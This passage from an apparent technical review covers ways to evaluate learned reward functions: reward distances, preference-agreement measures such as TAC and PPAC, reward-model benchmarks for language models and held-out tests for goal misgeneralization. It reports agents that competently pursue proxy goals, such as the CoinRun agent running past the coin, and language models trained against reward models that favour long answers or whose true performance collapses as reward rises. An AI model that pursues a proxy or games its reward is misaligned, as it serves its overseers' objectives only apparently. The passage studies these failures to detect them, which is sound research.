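A distance would be more useful if a small value guaranteed low regret and a large value guaranteed that high regret was possible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove both for a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison. Members of the family follow the same recipe: put each reward function into a canonical form, divide it by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. One canonical form replaces the reward of a move with

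expected reward of the move − V(start) + γ × expected V(end)

where V is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as moving at random, would collect from that position onwards.

This form removes shaping and any differences that average out in the given environment. For example, the two opposite rewards for a cup on a wobbly table both average zero, so the STARC distance between them is 0 if setting the cup down there is all the robot ever does. EPIC treats them as different. On a steadier table, the STARC distance would not be 0. The experimenter should therefore compute it for the environment where the robot will work, which may differ from the one where it was taught.

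When a change of policy does not lower the learned reward, the upper bound limits how much it can lower the intended reward. The loss, as a share of the gap in intended reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The lower bound guarantees that at least one such change causes a loss of at least another constant times the distance. The upper bound also applies to a robot that has learned its policy imperfectly, while EPIC's bound covers only the best policies. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with these up to constant factors, so there is little room for improvement in theory. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one kitchen but not in another.

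EPIC lacks both guarantees in this sense. Its bound scales with the overall size of the reward, which can be huge even when every policy the robot could follow earns nearly the same total reward. A loss of 1 is large if the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 positions and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. This improvement is modest, and a poor choice of how to measure size and distance had a larger effect. One such choice, combined with EPIC's canonical form, lowered the correlation to 0.052.

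Distances can also be inaccurate when they are estimated from samples. For a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 although the correct distance was 0, apparently because noise can only add to the distance. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, so the order was right but the values were wrong. Experimenters who use such estimates should include a shaped copy of the intended reward as a control, because they could otherwise mistake 0.90 for a serious divergence.

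### When most moves are missing from the sample

A robot's records usually contain only a small fraction of all conceivable moves. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines how this affects the canonical form when rewards are available only for the recorded moves. EPIC's usual estimate divides by the number of moves that should be present, so if many are missing, the averages are wrong and the shaping no longer cancels.

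One demonstration of the problem used eight positions and 1,000 random shapings of the same reward. The canonical reward of a given move should be the same under every shaping. Its standard deviation was 0 when the sample included all moves. It rose to 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing, although the unshaped reward was only 1.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the canonical form so that the leftover potentials cancel using moves that are likely to be in the sample. Under simplifying assumptions, its worst error from leftover shaping, relative to the size of the reward, is provably a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In simulations where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, less than 10% of all combinations were in the sample. EPIC then did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical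 form, and SRRD did much better than either.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to guess which of several agents had produced a reward function, by looking for the most similar examples. They tested seven domains, including robot manipulation, StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Averaged over the 28 combinations, plain correlation was right 67.3% of the time, EPIC 69.9%, DARD 70.0% and SRRD 73.6%. SRRD's lead over EPIC was significant in 22 combinations and its lead over DARD in 24. Recognising an agent is a different task from predicting regret, so the result does not show that SRRD would be better at finding harmful divergences. They also left out STARC, saying that V takes too long to compute. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because computing V only requires evaluating one fixed policy, which is usually easier than finding the best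 one.

### Closeness and success

Researchers now routinely report EPIC distances as evidence that a learned reward is good. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) does so for reward models that judge images. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports distances of 0.47 to 0.54 on four simulated tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for rival methods. This is an improvement, but a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5. The distance on a furniture assembly task was 0.07, but it was measured against labels for the stages of the job rather than a reward function. The sample also came from a policy trained on expert demonstrations, and in the maze the expert's moves hid Mirage completely.

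*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives reason for more caution, because it found almost no correlation between a reward function's distance from the benchmark's reward and the robot's success. Language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots without seeing the benchmark's own reward, then revised them after seeing how the robots did. On ten manipulation tasks, the resulting functions were 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four movement tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45 away, compared with 0.74. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and 0.08 on the movement tasks. Over five rounds of revision on the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

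This is consistent with the regret bound, which assumes that the robot finds the best policy and allows almost any regret at distances like these. The robots had limited training, so a reward that guided them well early on probably helped more than one that resembled the benchmark's. A moderate distance is therefore weak evidence for or against a learned reward.

The same study also shows that the reference reward can itself be wrong. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped facing backwards scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from the benchmark's reward would therefore still not be what the benchmark's designers meant.

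### The choice of situations

The cup and laptop example shows how strongly the distance depends on the sample, even when the two reward functions stay fixed. No shaping is involved, so we can correlate the costs of whole paths. In the lessons, each path has the same cost under the teacher's weights (1, 1) as under the learner's (1, 0), so the distance is 0. The distance rises to 0.46 if the laptop is on the short path in one situation out of ten, and to 0.75 if it is there in half of them.

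A single distance therefore means little without a description of the situations over which it was computed. It is safer to report separate distances for the lessons and for situations in which plausible proxies would give different scores. Unlike measuring regret, this doesn't require the robot to act, so an experimenter can score thousands of imaginary trips that pass over a laptop without training a policy or risking a real laptop. The experimenter still has to think of including laptops in the test situations.

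### Rewards and policies

All these distances compare reward functions, but a robot's policy may pursue something other than its learned reward. In the maze experiment, the two methods that learned from demonstrations trained a policy and a reward function together. Those policies earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as an agent trained on the intended reward. New agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The large distances correctly predicted that the new agents would fail, but they would have been misleading about the existing policies.

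An agent can also learn the wrong objective from the right reward. The agent that ran to the wrong place after its coin was moved had been trained on a reward for collecting the coin, so the distance between its training reward and the intended one was zero. Checking the reward model used to train a language model therefore does not show what the language model has learned to pursue.

An experimenter studying an imitator would first have to infer a reward function from its behaviour, and the result depends on the inference method. Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred rewards with three methods. In their bouncing-balls domain, SRRD identified the right agent 49.9% of the time with one method and 72.4% with another.

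### Which teaching studies can use them

To measure the distance between reward functions, a study needs an explicit one for both the teacher and the learner. The teacher must be simulated or have an assigned objective, and the learner must infer a reward instead of copying actions. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), for example, people taught a simulated robot arm assigned features, such as distance from a person, and the researchers scored the learned features by mean squared error. For complete reward functions learned this way, a distance that ignores scaling and shaping would be fairer than mean squared error.

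In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), 20 students taught a learner whose current reward map stayed on the screen. An experimenter could compute the distance between that map and an assigned target map after every lesson and see which lessons helped. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) tracked the EPIC distance while an algorithm learned from preferences in a ten-by-ten grid. The distance began to rise after 400,000 steps, so further training seems to have made the learned reward worse.

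If the intended reward exists but is difficult to evaluate, the learned reward can be compared with a stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the intended reward, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the intended one. If there is no intended reward to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, because a large cluster of similar results is more likely to be right. This is risky for taught robots, because ten learners given the same lessons may all have learned to ignore the laptop, and they would form a tight cluster around the wrong objective.

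*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards by how they rank whole trajectories. Teachers who cannot write down a reward function can still provide such rankings by saying which of two trajectories they prefer.

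## Agreement with the teacher's choices

An experimenter can test a learned reward function against the teacher's choices between trajectories. The teacher chooses one trajectory from each of a set of pairs that weren't used in the teaching, and the experimenter checks whether the reward function gives the chosen trajectory the higher score. Held-out preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does. Random guessing yields 50%.

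### Accuracy and log-likelihood

Accuracy treats a narrow preference and a strong one alike. Log-likelihood also takes account of confidence. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the usual assumption about teachers' choices to two options:

probability of preferring A = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

The experimenter takes the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gave to each of the teacher's choices, then averages over all pairs. The best possible value is 0, and giving both options equal probability yields −0.69. The negative of this average is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for learning rewards from preferences.

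In the cup example, a pair consists of the short path and the detour. In the lessons, the laptop is out of the way and the teacher always picks the short path. When the laptop is on the short path, the teacher picks the detour.

| Learned weights | Accuracy, lessons | Log-likelihood, lessons | Choice, laptop moved | Log-likelihood, laptop moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100% | −0.51 | Detour | −0.44 |
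| (1, 0) | 100% | −0.51 | Short | −0.91 |
| (10, 0) | 100% | −0.02 | Short | −4.02 |

On pairs from the lessons, the learner that ignores the laptop always agrees with the teacher and has the same log-likelihood as a learner with the teacher's weights.

The learner with weights (10, 0) even gets a better log-likelihood than the one with the right weights, (1, 1), only because larger weights make it more confident. This remains true if the laptop is on the short path in one pair out of ten. The average log-likelihoods are then −0.42 for (10, 0) and −0.51 for (1, 1), although the first learner is 90% accurate and the second 100%. The experimenter should therefore multiply each learner's weights by the number that makes them best fit a separate set of choices before comparing log-likelihoods.

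### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A learner may also give two trajectories exactly the same reward when the teacher prefers one of them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that handles such ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient or TAC:

TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of concordant pairs, which the teacher and the learned reward put in the same order, and Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y is the number tied only in the teacher's ranking. TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 90% gives a TAC of 0.8.

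Suppose the teacher ranks five trips that start at the same shelf and end at different spots on a long tray:

| Trip | Length | Nearness to laptop | Teacher's cost | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| E | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The five trips form ten pairs. The learner with weights (1, 0) ties A, B and C, which accounts for three pairs. It prefers C to D, while the teacher prefers D to C. The other six pairs are concordant, so TAC is (6 − 1) ÷ √(10 × 7) = 5 ÷ √70, or about 0.60. Leaving out the ties would give 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. A reader can't tell what is wrong from the TAC alone, but can from the list of pairs, because all four tied or discordant pairs include a trip that passes near the laptop.

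Teachers can also compare gambles, which can expose errors that choices between certain outcomes miss. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function orders only this one of the six pairs wrongly, so TAC is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

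Like the distances between reward functions, TAC is unaffected by potential shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation. But it depends heavily on which trajectories the teacher ranks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a mixture of clearly different behaviours, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test environment, TAC computed from 12 such trajectories correlated strongly with TAC computed from 1,200.

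Another precaution is to test on behaviour from a different source than the training data. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) tests reward models for robot manipulation on 250 episodes from two policies that produced none of the training episodes. It compares the models' ranking with partial credit awarded by people.

### Choosing and tuning rewards with TAC

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in a four-by-four grid. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and, in some rounds, the TAC of each reward function. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it, which the paper reports as a 41% relative increase. Nine of the 11 participants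 found the information most useful in one of the two versions that included TAC.

The study was small and involved no real expert. The task's own score, the number of time steps without hunger, determined both the ranking and which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people find a reward that raises a known score, but not that it captures what a person wants.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's choices. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs from a simulated moon lander. Another group of 11 practitioners then set eight reward weights for the lander. Six saw the TAC after every change of weights, while five saw only the total rewards of the trajectories in each pair. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of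 trials when the participant had seen the TAC and 20% when they hadn't (p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the TAC, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

To avoid this work, the researchers turned TAC into a training target. TAC itself is unsuitable because it changes only when a pair switches order, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

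Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (reward of A − reward of B))

Here y is 1 if the teacher prefers A and −1 if the teacher prefers B. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. On the moon lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of trials, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the pairs were labelled by lap time, Soft-TAC produced clearly faster drivers, with laps of 270.7 seconds compared with 277.7.

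The racing result comes from how the two losses penalise choices that the reward function gets badly wrong. Under cross-entropy, the penalty keeps growing with the size of the error, so a few choices that the available features cannot explain may cancel out many that they can. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, which protects against mislabelled pairs but could also keep the reward function from learning something the teacher cares about. For example, if the reward function starts out confidently wrong about the few pairs that involve a laptop, those pairs will hardly affect training. Once TAC is the training target, only pairs kept out of training can test the result.

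Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether TAC predicts which of two reward functions will train the preferred driver. A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, chose the preferred driver. TAC predicted these choices clearly better than chance only when computed from about 100 preferences. Their system had gathered at most 40 by the end of a run, so they concluded that its TAC filter had probably not helped much.

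### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

If every pair contrasts excellent behaviour with poor behaviour, even a flawed reward function can get all of them right. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, fill in the steps between the two. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, or PPAC, works as follows:

1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how good each action is, assuming that an expert takes over afterwards.
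2. Train a policy to copy the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift this policy gradually towards the better actions and save versions along the way. In theory, each version is better than the one before.
4. Run the saved policies from each starting position, rank them by the learned reward, and compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of improvement. PPAC is the average over all starting positions.

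If a reward function swaps two neighbouring policies out of five, for example, the correlation is 0.9.

Wang and colleagues compared the measures on a simulated running robot and on a grid task in which an agent fetches a key. Two of the reward functions added a bonus for an irrelevant goal, such as visiting a particular square.

| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid | PPAC, running |
|---|---|---|---|
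| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the flawed rewards from the true one, while TAC gives them all a perfect score. But TAC used only pairs of expert and half-trained behaviour, so the result reflects the pairs more than the formula. A STARC distance, which had access to the true reward, ranked the shaped reward below the small bonus in the running task, probably because of noise in the estimate.

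PPAC assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who acts optimally, and the experiments included no human choices. Wang and colleagues also warn that a high score is evidence for a reward function only within the range of the trajectories provided. If the preferred and rejected trips all come from lessons with the laptop out of the way, none of the policies in between will carry the cup over the laptop, so the learner with weights (1, 0) would again get a perfect score.

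### Why low error can leave high regret

A few laptop pairs in a large test set may not help either, for the same reason that Fluri and colleagues found no error threshold that is safe for every task. Suppose one of 1,000 recorded trips passes over a laptop. The learner with weights (1, 0) gets the cost of that trip wrong by 1 and all the others right, so its average error is only 0.001, but its regret is still 0.6 when it later finds a laptop on the short path.

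In a simplified version of the argument, if the average error is ε and a path makes up a share p of the data, the error on that path can be as large as ε ÷ p. A learner takes the wrong path only if it misjudges that path, the best path or both, so its regret is at most ε ÷ p, where p is the share of the rarer of the two. If p is one in 1,000, an average error below 0.0001 keeps regret below 0.1, but if p is one in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.0000001 to guarantee the same.

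A learner may seek out such errors, so an experimenter could train a policy on the learned reward and see what the policy does. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* argues for TAC instead, because TAC tests how a reward function ranks all trajectories, not just the top ones. *LEMUR* (2026) adds that a policy may succeed with a reward that merely correlates with the teacher's objective in the situations the policy visits. But mistakes at the top of the ranking are the ones the learner will act on, so it makes sense to use both tests and to ask the teacher about pairs that include the trained policy's own behaviour.

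### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Preference accuracy measures how often the reward model predicts people's choices correctly, but it doesn't measure the language model trained on those scores.

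*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three worse ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model, and the quality of their picks correlated strongly with their benchmark scores (0.87).

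Scores predicted results much less well when 17 reward models were used to train a language model. Low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they descended from a different model than the one being trained. A likely reason scores were less predictive for training is that picking among 16 answers uses only what the language model already writes, whereas training leads it to write new kinds of answers.

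Later studies confirm that accuracy predicts training results poorly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true objective. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that does not count wrong rankings as errors if the reward model scores the inferior answers below the language model's average answer, since training will not favour them anyway. This version usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

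*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result does not show that reasoning itself caused the lower ratings.

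*R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar benchmark scores. Reward rose steadily when a language model was trained with either judge, but with one of them the model's performance collapsed across general questions, science, coding and instruction following. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a smaller reward model tended to reward longer answers, a typical proxy objective.

Benchmarks for reward models may be improving. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's criteria, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with later performance than those of other benchmarks.

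A prediction can fail even when the reward model has the right objective. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write. Shang and colleagues show that scoring a mediocre answer too low, and so ranking it wrongly, can speed up training, because the language model is then less likely to get stuck on that answer. A learned reward that keeps rising while the true one falls is therefore a better sign of divergence than a true reward that rises slowly.

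### Inconsistent and mistaken choices

Even people with the same instructions often choose differently. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo to compare drivers by how well they won races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The judges agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. An automatic judge that makes no mistakes could exceed this figure, although Ma and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. If all disagreements were random mistakes and everyone made them equally often, each person would be wrong about 12% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 88% of their choices. But some disagreements may come from different ideas of sportsmanship.

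Random mistakes by the teacher can hide a divergence if the experimenter reports only overall accuracy. Suppose a test has 50 pairs, five of them with the laptop on the short path, and the teacher makes a mistake in 10% of all choices. On average, a learner with the right weights will match 45 choices, and one that ignores the laptop will match 41. That gap could easily be due to chance. On the five laptop pairs alone, the first learner will match 4.5 choices on average and the second 0.5. As with distances, the experimenter should report these pairs separately, and can make the contrast clearer by building pairs that differ in only one feature.

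Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If a teacher overlooks the laptop in every video, a learner that ignores laptops will agree with all of the teacher's choices. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a very steep curve, random errors don't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC. But the proof doesn't cover this teacher, because it requires the teacher to choose correctly more often than not on every pair.

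A learner can also misinterpret choices that contain no mistakes. Reward-learning algorithms usually assume that people add up the rewards, but in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the assumption that people judge the quality of the decisions fitted their choices better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that a learner making the usual assumption about such a person learns the advantage of each action instead of the reward. The advantage is how much worse the action is than the best one in that situation. In the lessons with the cup, it is 0 for the short path and −0.4 for the detour. When the laptop is on the short path, it is −0.6 for the short path and 0 for the detour. A learner that stored the first pair of numbers as rewards would predict every choice in the lessons but wrongly take the short path when the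 laptop was on it.

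## Transfer to held-out tasks

A transfer test gives the learner a task that was not part of the teaching and checks whether the learner does what the teacher wants. The experimenter needs only the learner's behaviour, not its reward function, so the test also works for imitators and language models. How much the test reveals about the objective depends on the task.

### Three kinds of held-out task

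Some held-out tasks are new instances of the training tasks, such as moving the cup from another spot on the shelf with the laptop still out of the way. Others require more skill, such as carrying a cup filled to the brim through a narrow gap. In a third kind, the intended objective and a likely proxy lead to different actions, as when the laptop is on the short path.

The robot with weights (1, 0) does well on every new instance because its proxy still agrees with the teacher's objective. It may spill the full cup, but so would a robot with the right weights and the same motor control. A direct test of what the robot has learned requires a task on which the two objectives disagree. This is one reason reward in training predicted reward in testing so unevenly in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's planning problems.

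*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines when a task, which it calls a level, distinguishes the true goal from a proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin.

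The words "at least one" matter because a robot may pass the test by luck. Suppose two paths are equally long and only one goes over the laptop. A robot that ignores laptops has no reason to prefer either, so it may happen to take the safe one. The experimenter should make the path over the laptop clearly shorter, or repeat the test many times.

A failure on a distinguishing task counts as divergence only if the learner stays competent. Competently pursuing the wrong goal is usually called *goal misgeneralization*, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes continued capability in its formal definition of the term.

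The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a bad result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Shah and colleagues never formally set a reference value, although two of their examples show a random policy's score for comparison. Regret avoids this problem because it measures performance against the best available behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

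*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known tests of this kind. The learners are agents that play simple video games, and the designer who chooses the reward acts as the teacher. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

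The researchers measured two kinds of failure separately. They measured lack of skill by how often the agent died or got stuck on the training levels. To measure whether it had the wrong goal, they placed coins randomly and counted how often it reached the end without the coin. An agent running to the right sometimes hits a coin by accident, so they also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so it was not ignoring the coin completely. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

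This behaviour could mean that the agent had learned to run right or that it had learned to head for the end wall. To find out which, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The wall test suggests that this is slightly wrong, because the agent carried on past that location. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The agent's reward estimates therefore fitted the proxy of reaching the wall, while its behaviour fitted the proxy of running right.

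An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the intended goal in training. In another game, agents collected keys and were rewarded for using them to open chests. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

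The same paper tests competence more formally. It compares how well a trajectory fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a mechanism that pursues none. In a small grid, this comparison gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a learner that headed for the goal's old position, and 7% to one that got stuck after its starting point had moved. The calculation needs a prior probability for every possible goal, so it becomes impractical in larger environments.

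### Scoring the true goal and the proxy

The study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a better model for evaluation, because it scores both goals. In its simplest game, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the suspected proxy is to reach the top left corner. Levels with the cheese in the corner do not distinguish the two goals, while most of the others do. The researchers trained agents only on the true reward. They then measured true return, the reward an agent collects under the true goal, and proxy return, the reward it would have collected under the proxy. Together with performance on the non-distinguishing levels, these scores separate cases that a single test score would mix up:

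| Return on non-distinguishing levels | True return on distinguishing levels | Proxy return on distinguishing levels | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the true goal |
| High | Low | High | The agent has learned the suspected proxy |
| High | Low | Low | It has learned some other proxy, or its skill does not carry over |
| Low | Low | Low | It lacks skill |

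Both returns can be high if a level lets the agent satisfy both goals. In the corner game, a mouse can visit the corner and then fetch the cheese. A second game makes the mouse choose by replacing the corner with a dish and ending as soon as the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to all, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner game and in a version of the keys game learned the proxy unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and had a high proxy return on the distinguishing ones, so the problem was not simply a lack of skill. The 2% that largely corrected the CoinRun agent therefore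 can't be assumed to be enough for other tasks.

The researchers also prove that a few distinguishing lessons may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a learner that fails in every distinguishing lesson, and only in those, has an average regret no greater than the share of lessons that are distinguishing. In the cup example, suppose the laptop is on the short path in 1% of the lessons. A robot that ignores the laptop has a regret of 0.6 in those lessons, but an average regret of 0.006 across all lessons. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave this fault in place.

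Walls cut off the cheese in some test mazes, so even a perfect agent could not have averaged a score of 1. To show what score was achievable, the researchers used agents trained only on distinguishing levels. Someone experimenting with a robot can do the same by explicitly teaching one learner about the laptop and using its score as the standard.

### How many random tests are enough?

Rare disagreements are also hard to find by random testing. If the two objectives disagree in a share *p* of situations, and the learner fails whenever they do, then

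probability of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of situations with a disagreement | 20 tests | 150 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 95% |

If the objectives disagree in 2% of situations, 20 random tests will miss the disagreement about two times out of three. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the experimenter needs roughly 3 ÷ *p* tests, where *p* is the fraction of situations in which the objectives disagree. Passing all 20 tests rules out, with 95% confidence, only disagreements in more than about 14% of situations.

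These figures are optimistic. If the learner fails in only half of the cases where the objectives disagree, the chance of noticing a 2% disagreement falls to 18% with 20 tests and 78% with 150. The formula also holds only if the tests come from the same range of situations as later use. If the experimenter draws them from the lessons, where the laptop is never in the way, *p* is zero and no number of tests will reveal the disagreement.

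A single failure does not prove divergence either. A robot with the right objective that slips in 2% of all tasks will fail about three times in 150 tests, the same number as a skilful robot that learned a proxy. A more efficient test uses, say, ten tasks with the laptop on the short path and ten without it. If the robot fails nine of the first ten and none of the second, occasional slips cannot explain the result.

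### Values taught to language models

Developers teach language models values and principles that should guide them in situations no training set can cover. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, taught models one value at a time and measured how their other values changed. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For each of 49 values, they trained copies of four models on 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly followed the value better. They also tried training on example answers alone.

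The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios, each with two possible actions recommended by different values. Another language model judged how far the learner's action followed each value. The transfer score is the share of the possible change that occurred. For example, a model that follows a value 60% of the time before training on a different value and 80% afterwards scores 0.5, because it made half of the possible 40-point gain. A drop from 60% to 45% scores −0.25, because it is a quarter of the possible 60-point drop.

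The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted transfer between them, with a correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues got up to 0.45 by comparing the models' activations, the numbers inside the network, while the models processed answers that followed or violated each value. Any such symmetric measure could have reached at most about 0.89. A teacher who knows only the values' names therefore can't foresee the side effects of teaching one of them, and even comparing activations can't replace testing for them.

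Teaching a model one value may change another in a way the teacher wanted, didn't want or never considered. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The experimenter can therefore use transfer scores to detect divergence only by comparing them with a reference.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) held out whole subjects and replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The comparison model had the same amount of training but none of these conversations. The taught model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests,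 30 improvements and three deteriorations were statistically significant.

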